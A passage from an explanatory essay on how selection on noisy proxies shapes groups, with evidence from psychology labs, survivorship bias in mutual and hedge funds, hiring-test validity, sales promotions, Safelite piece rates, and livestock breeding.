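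Fly immunology is the one field here with some evidence of a decline. Irreplicable claims became more common, and *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* links the increase to heads of labs who first published in the field in 1995 or later. One would expect this if the mix of people changed while individuals did not. Selection within the field could produce such a pattern, but so could the arrival of outsiders drawn to a growing field. In the Price equation, these outsiders are newcomers without predecessors, not offspring of the field's most successful labs.

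### Did researchers change, or did others replace them?

Psychology's improvement seems too fast for lab turnover alone to explain. Suppose each lab head stays for 30 years and all labs run equal numbers of studies. After a decade, a third of the labs would be new. Even if every study in the new labs had at least 250 participants, the median could reach 250 only if at least a quarter of the studies in the older labs were that large too. It is unlikely that all the new labs' studies were that large, so many existing labs must have enlarged their samples. The calculation would change if new labs published much more than old ones, or if we counted turnover among the students who run the studies, since students change every few years.

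The timing supports the same conclusion. Samples began to grow rapidly around 2015, after years of public criticism and as services for recruiting participants online became common. Bogdan suggests that these services made large samples accessible to more researchers. In the simulations' terms, the services reduced how much output a lab loses by being careful, which would weaken selection for small studies and also make it easier for existing labs to change.

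Selection may also have helped, because the rewards have changed. According to the Association for Psychological Science, top journals used to publish weaker results than other journals on average, but now publish stronger ones. If publications in those journals still lead to jobs, hiring should now favour researchers with stronger results. Better methods would then spread through the same mechanism that Smaldino and McElreath blame for spreading bad ones. However, the association between top universities and fragile results has not weakened.

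Nobody seems to have measured how much of the improvement came from each source. One could compare the share of fragile results before 2012 and after 2020 among psychologists who published in both periods. If that share fell by about six percentage points, established researchers changed as much as the field as a whole. If it stayed near 32%, the improvement must have come from newcomers and from changes in who publishes the most.

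## Field evidence from investment funds

Investment funds publish their returns every month, and databases record when they open, grow and close, so selection is much easier to measure among funds than among labs. Investors want skill, meaning returns above what anyone could earn by taking the same risks. The proxy is past returns, which also reflect luck. Fund companies close funds with poor returns or merge them into others, and investors move money toward funds with good returns.

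### Survivorship bias

The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4% on average that year. Ten years later, the average 1986 return of those still open was 14.7%, according to a study by the data firm Lipper that Swedroe describes in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*. The average rose without anyone revising a fund's record, because 24% of the funds had disappeared, and their 1986 returns must have averaged only about 9.3%. The survivors' average therefore overstates by 1.3 percentage points what someone who picked a fund at random in 1986 could expect. Researchers call this overstatement survivorship bias.

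Suppose that yearly returns across funds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the worst-performing tenth of funds close at the end of the year. The survivors' average return that year is then about 2 points higher than the average of all funds. If the differences between funds were pure luck, the survivors' expected average return next year is the same as if no fund had closed. If the differences were partly skill, some of the advantage would last, but regression to the mean would remove the rest.

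Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, measured survivorship bias in the records of 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. About 3.6% of funds disappeared each year, and these had returned about four percentage points a year less than the survivors. Counting only funds still open at the end overstated the average yearly return more in longer samples, by 0.07 points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

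The bias grows with the length of the sample because companies seem to judge a fund on several years of returns. Suppose a fund closes when its total return over two years is too low. The most recent year has counted toward only one test, but an earlier year has usually counted toward two, one with the year before and one with the year after. Survivors' earlier returns have therefore gone through more selection. If companies judged each year separately, the bias would be the same for any length of sample. Carhart and colleagues simulated funds whose returns were independent from year to year. With realistic closure rates, the bias in 30-year samples ranged from 0.40 points when companies looked at one year to 0.73 when they looked at ten. The real figure is higher, perhaps because some of the closed funds were consistently bad, which no fund in the simulation could be.

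Other estimates differ partly because researchers count different funds. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and used the terms of each merger to work out what investors received. An earlier draft by Carhart (1997), also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, puts their estimates at between zero and 2% a year, compared with 1.4% from Burton Malkiel and 0.8% from Stephen Brown and William Goetzmann. Elton and colleagues included only funds with more than $15 million, although Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2010), in a paper also called *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that survival depends more on performance among small funds. For 1991 to 2020, Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* gives a bias of 0.60 points in the median fund's risk-adjusted return. (Dimensional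 is itself a fund company.)

Estimates are higher for hedge funds, which are lightly regulated private funds that report to commercial databases voluntarily. Liang (2000), in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*, found a bias of more than 2% a year, and Dieter Kaiser and Florian Haberfelner found 2.8% for 2002 to 2010, according to a summary by Steve LeCompte.

Voluntary reporting also leaves different gaps in each database. Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019), in *Hedge Fund Performance*, merged seven databases and found that nearly half of the 26,432 funds appeared in only one. Average returns in three of the best single databases were 0.58 to 1.25 points a year higher than in the merged data. When a fund stopped reporting to one database, another sometimes recorded its later returns, which averaged 11 points a year below the hedge-fund index. So even a database that keeps the records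 of every closed fund can be missing their worst returns.

Including the closed funds can also make skill look too low. Suppose every fund has an equal chance of returning 10 points above or below the market each year, regardless of skill, and closes after its first bad year. After two years, the records look like this:

| First year | Second year | Share of funds | Fund's average |
|---|---|---|---|
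| −10 | Closed | 50% | −10 |
| +10 | −10 | 25% | 0 |
| +10 | +10 | 25% | +10 |

The funds that are still open average +10. But the average of all the funds' averages is −2.5, even though each fund's expected return is zero, because a fund that closes after bad luck has no later years to offset it. Averaging over years instead of funds gives the correct answer, zero, because there are as many good years as bad ones. A study summarized by the CFA Institute (2013) estimates this "reverse survivorship bias" at roughly half a point a year among mutual funds.

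A fund's closure doesn't always reflect a lack of skill, either. As the Investment Adviser Association's *Rethinking Survivorship* (2021) points out, index funds, which only track a market, close too. Yet the success rates in Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) count every closure as a failure. By that measure, only 25% of actively managed funds survived the ten years to June 2026 and beat comparable index funds. Among US funds that buy large, fast-growing companies, 66% of those open twenty years ago have closed, and fewer than 1% beat their indexed rivals.

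### Winning streaks

Of 1,000 funds with no skill, about 500 will beat the median in a given year, 250 will do so two years in a row and 31 will do so five years in a row. Those 31 records will look like skill, so streaks are evidence of skill only if they are more common than chance alone would produce.

Recent US data do not clearly show that funds stay in the top half more often than chance would predict. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. They conclude that outperformance tends to be luck. But 49% of the funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

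The yearly figures may explain why the two results differ. If each year's returns were like independent coin tosses, about half of the remaining funds should have dropped out each year. Instead, 59% of the 2021 winners stayed in the top half in 2022, only 12% of those stayed in 2023, 74% of the remaining funds stayed in 2024, and 88% of those stayed in 2025. Funds that hold similar shares probably rise and fall together, and their luck can last for years before it turns. Among small-company funds, 58% of those in the top quarter for 2016–2020 were in the bottom quarter for 2021–2025. A streak in one kind of market can be almost worthless as a sign of skill even if the yearly results are not independent.

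Survivorship can also make returns look predictable when they are not. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that this happens when some funds are more volatile than others and the failures are removed. Suppose no fund has skill, the standard deviation of yearly returns is 5 points for stable funds and 20 for volatile ones, and any fund that falls 20 points below average closes. Almost every stable fund survives, so the stable survivors' returns stay close to that average. The volatile survivors' returns are nearly 6 points above it each year, because their worst results are missing. In a database of survivors, the funds that did well one year will therefore tend to do well the next.

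If companies consider more than one year of performance when deciding which funds to close, the error can go the other way. Suppose 1,000 equally volatile funds without skill compete for two years, and companies close those that fall below the median in both. About 250 close. About half of the first year's winners win again, but all the surviving first-year losers win in the second year, because the funds that lost twice have closed. Losing in the first year therefore seems to predict winning in the second.

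Carhart and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger among US mutual funds, since leaving out the closed funds made performance look less persistent. With all funds included, past winners still outperformed past losers, but four simple features of their portfolios explained most of the gap. One was a tendency to hold shares that had recently risen, which takes no special skill.

### Funds incubated in private

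Some companies start several funds with their own money, run them privately for a few years, and then open some to investors and close the others, a practice called incubation. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk and attracted more money when they opened, but the outperformance then disappeared. Nearly a quarter of new funds began this way between 1996 and 2005, according to the Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. In one case, a company incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance after opening to the public was mediocre.

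If a company starts ten funds whose managers have no skill, and yearly returns again have a standard deviation of 10 points, luck alone will put the best fund about 15 points above the average in one year, or about 9 points a year above it over three years. Incubation also inflates the apparent performance of the whole industry, because databases often add the winners' early returns and never list the losers. Evans found that excluding young funds removes this bias, but excluding small funds does not.

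In an earlier paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) examined which returns companies use to make the choice. The funds they opened had returned over 13 percentage points a year more than those they closed, but the two groups did not differ significantly once he adjusted for risk. Among funds already on the market, those with higher total returns were also less likely to close, while risk-adjusted returns made no detectable difference, although some earlier studies had found that they did. Yet the companies promoted managers based on risk-adjusted returns, not total returns. They seem to have used a better measure of skill for choosing staff than for choosing products, presumably because many investors look only at total returns. Selection on total returns should favour risky funds while markets rise, whether or not their managers have any skill.

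In incubation, the fund company decides which record to show, knowing that investors respond to records. The manager of the winning fund may have invested honestly, but the company is gaming the measure by selecting among its funds, like the lab head who shifts work to a less careful researcher. Companies can also raise the score itself. *Star Creation* reports that some subsidize their incubated funds and stop once the public has bought in. An ordinary closure is harder to classify. A company may merge a failing fund because it no longer makes money, but the merger also removes an embarrassing record from the company's list.

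However, Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the incubated funds that companies opened to the public had underperformed in incubation. Companies tended to launch these in categories that were attracting a lot of money, so demand for a type of fund can matter more than a fund's own returns.

### When money follows past returns

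Survivorship bias misleads people who read the data, but it doesn't by itself change the funds, and restoring the missing records largely corrects it. Investors do change the industry when they move their money to past winners. In the Price equation for this process, w is the growth of a fund's share of all invested money, and the trait is skill. If past returns were pure luck, the covariance between the two would be zero on average, and the average dollar would be managed with the same skill as before.

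Even if past returns reflect skill, investors may gain nothing by following them. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green modeled this (their abstract appears in the bibliography *Fund Performance*). Suppose a manager can find $10 million a year in bargains, however much money she has to invest, and charges a 1% fee. With $100 million, her fund beats the market by 10% before the fee and 9% after it. Investors notice and bring her more money until she manages $1 billion. The same bargains then add only 1%, which the fee cancels. Her past returns did reflect her skill, but they no longer predict high returns because investors acted on them. This is close to what Goodhart originally described, and it involves neither gaming nor any loss of skill. In the Price equation's terms, selection has caused a change within the unit, since the fund's returns fall as it grows.

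The evidence from hedge funds fits this account fairly well. Joenväärä and colleagues found that hedge funds beat their benchmarks by 3.1 to 4.5 percentage points a year before fees, but not after fees. Larger funds and those with recent inflows tended to do worse, and the persistence of returns almost vanished when larger funds were given more weight.

US mutual fund investors as a group show no sign of having moved their money to worse funds. Morningstar reports that over the past ten years the average dollar in active funds did better than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories. It credits investors' preference for cheaper, better funds. Of the cheapest fifth of funds, 33% survived and beat their indexed rivals, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. Size may also lower fees, since a large fund can spread its costs over more money. Either way, counting funds rather than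 dollars can make investors' results look worse than they were. Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley raise this objection to S&P's scorecards, as LeCompte explains in *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?*.

### Filter or cumulative selection?

Closing the worst funds is a fairly loose filter. Ganti and colleagues found that companies closed or merged 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US stock funds within the next five years, but also 10% of the best-performing quarter. New funds replace many of those that close. Of the 169 Nordic hedge funds active at the start of 2015, only 55 remain, according to HedgeNordic (2026), but about 15 new ones have opened each year.

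Selection can accumulate only if new funds inherit whatever made the old ones succeed. They can't inherit luck, but skill might pass from a successful manager to the analysts she trains. If newcomers mostly learned from the best, we would expect new funds to outperform, but Rohleder and colleagues found no significant outperformance among them. The evidence on performance therefore suggests that selection filters funds but does not accumulate.

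Other traits are easier to copy, such as a fund's fees, investment style and level of risk. Evans found that companies were more likely to open an incubated fund if its category had been attracting money, so popular styles spread. If risky funds top the rankings and companies launch more funds like them, risk-taking could increase over generations of funds, much as carelessness did in the simulated labs. Testing this would require tracing new funds to the ones they imitate and checking whether the new funds take more risk than those they replace.

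## Field evidence from hiring and promotion

Employers choose people much as investors choose funds, using scores that reflect both merit and luck. But applicants can study for a test or rehearse for an interview, whereas a fund's past returns are fixed. A hiring score can therefore become less useful because applicants respond to it, or because the people who remain after each round of selection differ too little on it.

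A typical employer screens applicants on credentials such as years of experience, gives a test, interviews those who pass, and later promotes some of the people it hired. Psychologists judge each method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For two decades most relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of the summary's figures were too high. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the old and new estimates.

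| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If scores and performance are normally distributed, a validity of 0.42 means the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker about 64% of the time. For years of experience, the figure is 52%, barely better than chance. Experience is one of the harder scores to inflate, so its low validity probably has little to do with applicants' behaviour.

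Applicants have more influence over their results in the later steps. Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve on work samples and job-knowledge tests through study and practice. This is mostly harmless, because someone who studies for a job-knowledge test learns about the job, so the target rises along with the proxy. Rehearsing interview answers or giving flattering answers on an integrity questionnaire is more likely to raise only the score.

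However, we can learn little about such gaming from the figures in the table, because most validity studies test people who already have the job. Sackett and colleagues report that 76% of the studies in a large review of integrity tests used current employees, as did 98% of those in a review of work samples. Employees who take a test for research have much less reason to fake than applicants do. So the modest validities must have other causes, and faking by real applicants could lower them further.

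### Why tests look weak among people already hired

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.31 among applicants, and a firm hires the top tenth on this test alone. On average, its recruits will perform about 0.54 standard deviations better than the average applicant would have. But among the recruits, the correlation between test score and performance will be only about 0.13. A manager who checks the test against the performance of current staff may conclude that it is useless, even though hiring on it raised their average performance.

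This is the range restriction described earlier. It occurs even when applicants don't change their behavior, and the test works just as well on the next group of applicants.

Unreliable performance ratings also make tests look like weaker predictors than they are. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and Sackett and colleagues usually assume that such ratings have a reliability of 0.60. To estimate how well a test predicts actual performance, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of 0.60, which raises a correlation of 0.24 to 0.31. Few researchers object to this correction in principle.

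The correction for range restriction is more disputed because it requires knowing how widely scores varied among applicants, which studies of current employees rarely have data on. Researchers therefore used to average the corrections from the few studies that had this data and apply the result to all the others. In a review of 120 European studies of cognitive tests, for example, only 20 supplied a correction factor. In those 20, scores varied on average 1.61 times as much among applicants as among the people hired. Applying this factor to every study, along with the correction for unreliable ratings, raised the estimated validity from 0.29 to 0.62.

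But 78% of those studies had tested current employees, whom their firms had usually hired by some other method. If a firm hires half its applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired falls to 60% of its original value. If it hires half of them on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the figure is about 92%. Sackett and colleagues conclude that the usual corrections assumed severe restriction when it was mild. They made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, accepting that the result might be slightly too low.

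### The dispute over cognitive tests

Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 for cognitive tests came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of a US Employment Service test battery. Hunter estimated that the standard deviation of scores among the workers studied was only 67% of that among applicants. Sackett and colleagues consider this implausible, because it would require nearly every firm to have hired very selectively on an almost identical test. A later set of 264 comparable studies gave 94%. Another reanalysis of the older reports gave 77%. Sackett, Berry and colleagues adjust this to 86% in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce.

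The result depends heavily on these percentages. With the standard formula for selection directly on the test, an uncorrected validity of 0.31 becomes 0.33 if the hired group has 94% of the applicants' standard deviation, 0.35 if it has 86%, and 0.44 if it has 67%. Even the middle estimate, 0.35, leaves cognitive tests well below their former place at the top of the list.

Critics reply that restriction may have occurred even where no one recorded it. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that many of the workers may well have been hired partly on cognitive tests, since such tests have long been a mainstay of hiring. Other critics cite evidence that studies of applicants and of current employees find similar validities. Sackett and colleagues answer that a 1984 review cited as part of this evidence supports their own position. The review found an average validity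 of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the firm did not use the test to hire, and 0.26 among applicants when it did. The fall from 0.30 to 0.26 is what the range-restriction formula predicts if using the test narrows the spread of scores by about 14%.

Sackett and colleagues also say they favour correcting for range restriction whenever the necessary data exist. The disagreement is therefore about how workers in old studies got their jobs, which is often impossible to find out. It continues, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the continued use of the tests.

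A newer review of 113 studies from this century puts the validity of cognitive tests at only 0.23. The review suggests that jobs now involve less manufacturing and more teamwork, so supervisors judge a broader kind of performance. If so, the tests predict less because the performance being judged has changed, which involves neither gaming nor selection. Critics suspected that the newer studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting rival tests. Sackett, who worked on the review, reports that a preliminary check found no sign of this.

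### Automated résumé screening

The estimates above describe older methods. Sackett and colleagues note that many readers wanted a comparison with newer ones, such as automatically scored essays and video interviews, but that there was still not enough evidence for one in 2023. Automated résumé screening could fail even if applicants don't try to game it, and we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large the effects could be under given assumptions.

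Suppose an employer uses a language model to score résumés, and the model adds one standard deviation to the score of any résumé that a language model helped write. Half the applicants used such help, for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job, and the scores are otherwise normally distributed. If the employer keeps the top 10%, about 87% of those shortlisted will have used a language model. Their scores before the bonus will average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a shortlist chosen on those scores alone. The screen still helps, but less than it would without the bonus, even if no applicant knows about the preference.

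If applicants find out about the bonus and all start using a language model, they all get the same bonus, so the shortlist is again as good as it would be with no bonus. In this example, gaming repairs the damage that selection did. The repair would be incomplete if some applicants lacked access to the right model, or if rewriting also hid real differences between applicants.

A different problem arises when many employers use the same screen. Suppose ten employers each shortlist 30% of the same applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, only about 3% of applicants would get on no shortlist. If all ten use the same screen with the same settings, 70% get on none. Each employer gets as good a shortlist as it would if it alone used the screen, so none has a reason to notice a problem. But a good applicant whom the screen wrongly rejects is rejected by all ten employers, like the firms in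 Denrell's simulation whose luck is fixed when they enter. No employer learns of the mistake, because nobody hires that applicant.

### When the best salespeople become managers

Researchers who study promotion also lack data on the people who were passed over. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) worked around this problem in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. The Peter Principle, which Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull introduced in a satirical 1969 book, is the idea that organizations promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at. Benson and colleagues tested a narrower version, that firms give current performance more weight than they would if their only goal were to choose good managers.

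Their data cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. They measured a manager's quality by how much workers' sales changed when those workers moved to or from that manager, adjusting for firm-wide changes. A manager therefore gets no credit for taking over a strong team.

Doubling a worker's sales was associated with a 32% higher chance of promotion in a given month. Among those who became managers, doubling their earlier sales was associated with 6.1% lower sales for each of their subordinates. The 6.1% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. The estimated drop was slightly larger for managers who took over a team other than their own.

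This pattern can arise even if selling well does not make people bad at managing. Suppose that sales and leadership are unrelated and normally distributed among all workers, and that a firm promotes the 4% with the highest sum of the two. Among those promoted, the correlation between sales and leadership will be about −0.77, because weak sellers are promoted only if they are outstanding leaders. The new managers' leadership will average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all workers. Promoting on leadership alone would raise that to 2.15, while promoting on sales alone would reduce it to zero.

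A negative relationship among managers also doesn't prove that firms favour top sellers. A firm could require the same expected leadership from everyone and still find that its weaker sellers made better managers on average, if a few of them were exceptional leaders. Benson and colleagues therefore compared workers who only just got promoted. When a firm promotes unusually many people in one month, it includes some it would otherwise have passed over. Among these borderline cases, too, the better sellers made worse managers, which suggests that firms had required less expected leadership from them.

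Benson and colleagues estimate that the best promotion policy they could construct from the available data would have raised average managerial quality by 30%. That is a substantial loss, and it doesn't require gaming, because sales can measure selling accurately and still be a poor basis for choosing managers. The estimate doesn't show that the firms' managers were worse than randomly chosen workers would have been, since it compares them only with that policy.

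The firms' records already contained a better predictor of managerial performance. Workers who had shared more of their sales with colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them, possibly because shared sales are easier to fake than revenue. If collaboration counted toward promotion, workers could add fake collaborators by trading credit for sales. A firm that chooses its score to prevent gaming may therefore promote the wrong people.

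The firms may also have accepted worse managers to motivate their sales staff. Workers who sell more in the hope of promotion are not gaming the measure, since the firm wants the sales. Consistent with this explanation, firms gave sales less weight in promotions when managers led larger teams, where bad management does more harm, and when commissions already gave workers a strong incentive to sell.

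### Safelite Glass

Data from Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windows, can show how much of a change came from workers acting differently and how much from having different workers. During 1994 and 1995, the company gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both systems.

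Output per worker was 36% higher under piece rates, after allowing for the month and year. When Lazear compared workers only with themselves, the increase was 20%. So about five-ninths of the gain came from the same people installing more windows, and the rest from differences in who was working under each system. The published version, also called *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), reports a total gain of 44%. The two versions probably agree more closely than they appear to, because the earlier figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary increases of about 43% and 22%.

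The remaining four-ninths measures selection only roughly. It includes new hires, whom the Price equation counts separately. It could also partly reflect the order in which Safelite moved people to piece rates, since the company began with areas where wages were lower. But there is direct evidence that the workforce changed. After the switch, turnover fell among the most productive installers relative to the least productive. New hires installed slightly fewer windows than people hired earlier (3.00 a day compared with 3.17), but Lazear calculates that their lack of experience more than explains the difference.

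The gain also grew from 29% just after the switch to 55% a year later, in an analysis that did not follow individual workers. Lazear thinks installers learned to work faster, but notes that slower ones may have left.

Safelite also shows that rewarding a measure does not have to ruin it. An installer who broke a windscreen had to buy the new glass and fit it without pay, so rushing was costly. In some cases a randomly chosen colleague had to do the repair unpaid, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. The company's profits rose.

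Paid sick leave fell by almost 60% after the switch, but Lazear found almost no change in how much any given worker took. Those who took the most had left, and their replacements took little. A manager who saw only the average would probably have concluded that installers were responding to the incentive, since those on piece rates lost money by staying home.

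## Breeding experiments: selection on subjects that cannot game

Safelite's installers knew what the company was paying for, so Lazear had to work out how much of the gain came from installers responding to the pay. Farm animals don't know what a breeder is counting. The breeder also chooses which animals reproduce, can measure how closely offspring resemble their parents, and can keep an unselected line under the same conditions for comparison. If the selected line gets worse at something and the unselected line doesn't, gaming cannot be the reason.

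### The breeder's equation

Suppose a dairy breeder keeps only the cows with the highest milk yields as parents. Their average lead over the whole herd is the selection differential, S. Their offspring will keep only part of this lead, because the parents also had luck with their feed, their health and the weather. The breeder's equation gives the expected gain per generation:

R = h²S

Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If the parents yield 1,000 kg more than average and heritability is 0.30, their offspring should yield 300 kg more than average. This is the same calculation as shrinkage, with genetic value as the target and everything else as error.

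For several traits at once, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the changes in the trait averages. The selection gradient, β, lists how much each trait adds to an animal's relative number of offspring when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair. For yield (trait 1) and health (trait 2), this gives

change in yield = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

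change in health = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

A breeder who ignores health sets β₂ to zero, but health still changes by G₁₂β₁. Geneticists call this a correlated response. It occurs when the same genes affect both traits, or when the genes for each lie so close on a chromosome that animals tend to inherit them together.

Suppose yield has a heritability of 0.30, health has a heritability of 0.10, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. If we measure both traits in standard deviations, G₁₁ is 0.30, G₂₂ is 0.10 and G₁₂ is −0.4 × √(0.30 × 0.10), or about −0.069. If a breeder keeps the top 20% of animals on yield, their average yield is 1.40 standard deviations above the herd's, so β₁ is 1.40. In each generation yield rises by 0.42 standard deviations and health falls by 0.097. If G stays the same for ten generations, yield rises by 4.2 standard deviations and health falls by almost one.

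This may not be visible in the herd's records. Good feed and housing improve both traits, which pushes the observed correlation up. In this example, a correlation of only 0.09 between the non-genetic parts would cancel the genetic one, and high-yielding animals would look as healthy as the rest. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, warn that the observed correlation reveals neither the size nor the sign of the genetic one. So checking that high scorers look fine today doesn't establish that selecting them is safe.

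To protect health, the breeder can rank animals on an index, a weighted sum of both traits. If a standard deviation of health counts 0.69 times as much as one of yield, the two terms in the health equation cancel and health stays level. If the breeder still keeps 20% of the animals, yield rises by 0.29 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.42, nearly a third less.

### Broilers and turkeys

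Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 studies of side effects in chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. The most striking cases were broilers, chickens raised for meat. Breeders had selected them almost entirely on body weight at a given age, very strictly and with short generations. Dutch broilers gained 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 grams in 1996.

One of the studies compared a 1991 commercial strain with a line that dated from 1957 and had since bred at random. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, against 2.2% of the 1957 line. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a leg bone abnormality, affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the others. The two lines came from different original populations, so selection for growth may not explain all of the difference.

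Chickens bred for high weight can become heavier by losing the ability to feel full, though no breeder set out to produce this change. In one experiment, researchers damaged the part of the brain that controls hunger. Hens from a line bred for low weight became obese, but hens from a line bred for high weight did not, which suggests that the heavy hens' sense of fullness was already impaired. Researchers could also force-feed day-old chicks from the light line 150% more than they ate by choice, but they could not overfeed chicks from the heavy line.

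Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. Without human help, the heaviest males would probably have left fewer offspring, which would have slowed the trend. But breeders switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. When researchers exposed turkeys to a bacterial disease, 72.1% of a line bred for weight died, compared with 43.6% of a randomly bred line.

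The review set out to collect undesirable effects, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are, and Rauw and colleagues expect that selection has had welcome side effects too. Whether the broilers are a case of proxy failure also depends on the target. Body weight was a bad proxy for the chickens' health but a good one for cheap meat, since a farm that loses 10% of its birds instead of 2%, but grows them twice as fast, still produces far more meat.

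### Hens in shared cages

Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may therefore pick aggressive hens that lay well but reduce their cage-mates' egg production.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, set out the theory. In a cage of n birds, a hen's genes affect her own performance once (the direct effect, D) and that of each of her n − 1 cage mates (the social effect, A). Her total genetic contribution is D + (n − 1)A. If cage mates are unrelated and the breeder selects individual birds, the response is proportional to

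Var(D) + (n − 1) Cov(D, A)

In a cage of nine, the response to selection becomes negative once the covariance falls below minus one-eighth of the direct variance. Selecting the best survivors can then produce a flock that survives less well, because even a slight harm to each neighbour is multiplied by eight.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports a breeding programme, begun in 1982, in which he housed each father's daughters together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole group. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, and output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. Hens survived an average of 348 days of the year, up from 169, and laid on 68% of days, up from 52%. Longer survival alone would have roughly doubled output, so it accounted for more than half of the gain.

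The unselected control hens lived in single-bird cages, where 9.1% died, so they can't show how much deaths in shared cages would have varied from year to year without selection. Ellen and colleagues note that deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to conditions such as lighting and crowding. But the seventh generation also had better plumage than control and commercial hens when all three lived in shared cages. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that survival got worse when Muir and his collaborators selected individual birds from the same original population.

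In their own, neater comparison, they bred two lines of quail for body weight at 43 days and ranked the birds in both with the same statistical method. In one line, 16 birds from the same father shared each cage, while in the other no two cage mates had the same father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, and death rates were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. In a family cage, a bird that harms its neighbours holds back its own relatives, whose weights the ranking method uses to judge that bird. The score therefore included some of the harm that it missed in the mixed cages.

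In this experiment, the estimated direct genetic variance was 24.6 and the covariance was −1.2, so with 15 cage mates the expression above comes to 24.6 − (15 × 1.2) = 6.6. When a breeder selects on individuals alone, harm to neighbours therefore cancels almost three-quarters of the progress that the ordinary breeder's equation would predict.

Results under commercial conditions have been more modest. Ellen and colleagues describe a programme that selected hens on how long their relatives survived in family cages. The selected line outlived a control line by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Breeders had to choose parents before most of the survival data came in, so selection was weak. Selecting individuals also does not always backfire. From their estimates for unrelated cage mates, Ellen and colleagues predict that it would lengthen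 survival by 9.7 days in purebred hens and shorten it by 8.1 days in crossbred hens.

### Milk and fertility in dairy cows

Between 1964 and 2004, the average yearly milk yield of US Holstein cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while the time they needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Farming also changed a great deal in those years, but the University of Minnesota had kept two lines of Holsteins under the same management since 1964, one unselected and one selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. They also found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed. In those regions, the effects of genetic variants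 on milk and on fertility were more negatively correlated than in the genome as a whole.

Rauw and colleagues also summarize other selection experiments, whose results are less consistent. Jerseys selected for milk took 110 days to conceive after calving, compared with 99 for controls. In a study of only 20 Holsteins, the selected cows took 217 days and the controls 74, while a study of 625 found no difference in trend. Small samples often produce extreme results, so the 11-day gap in Jerseys is probably a better guide than the 143-day gap in Holsteins.

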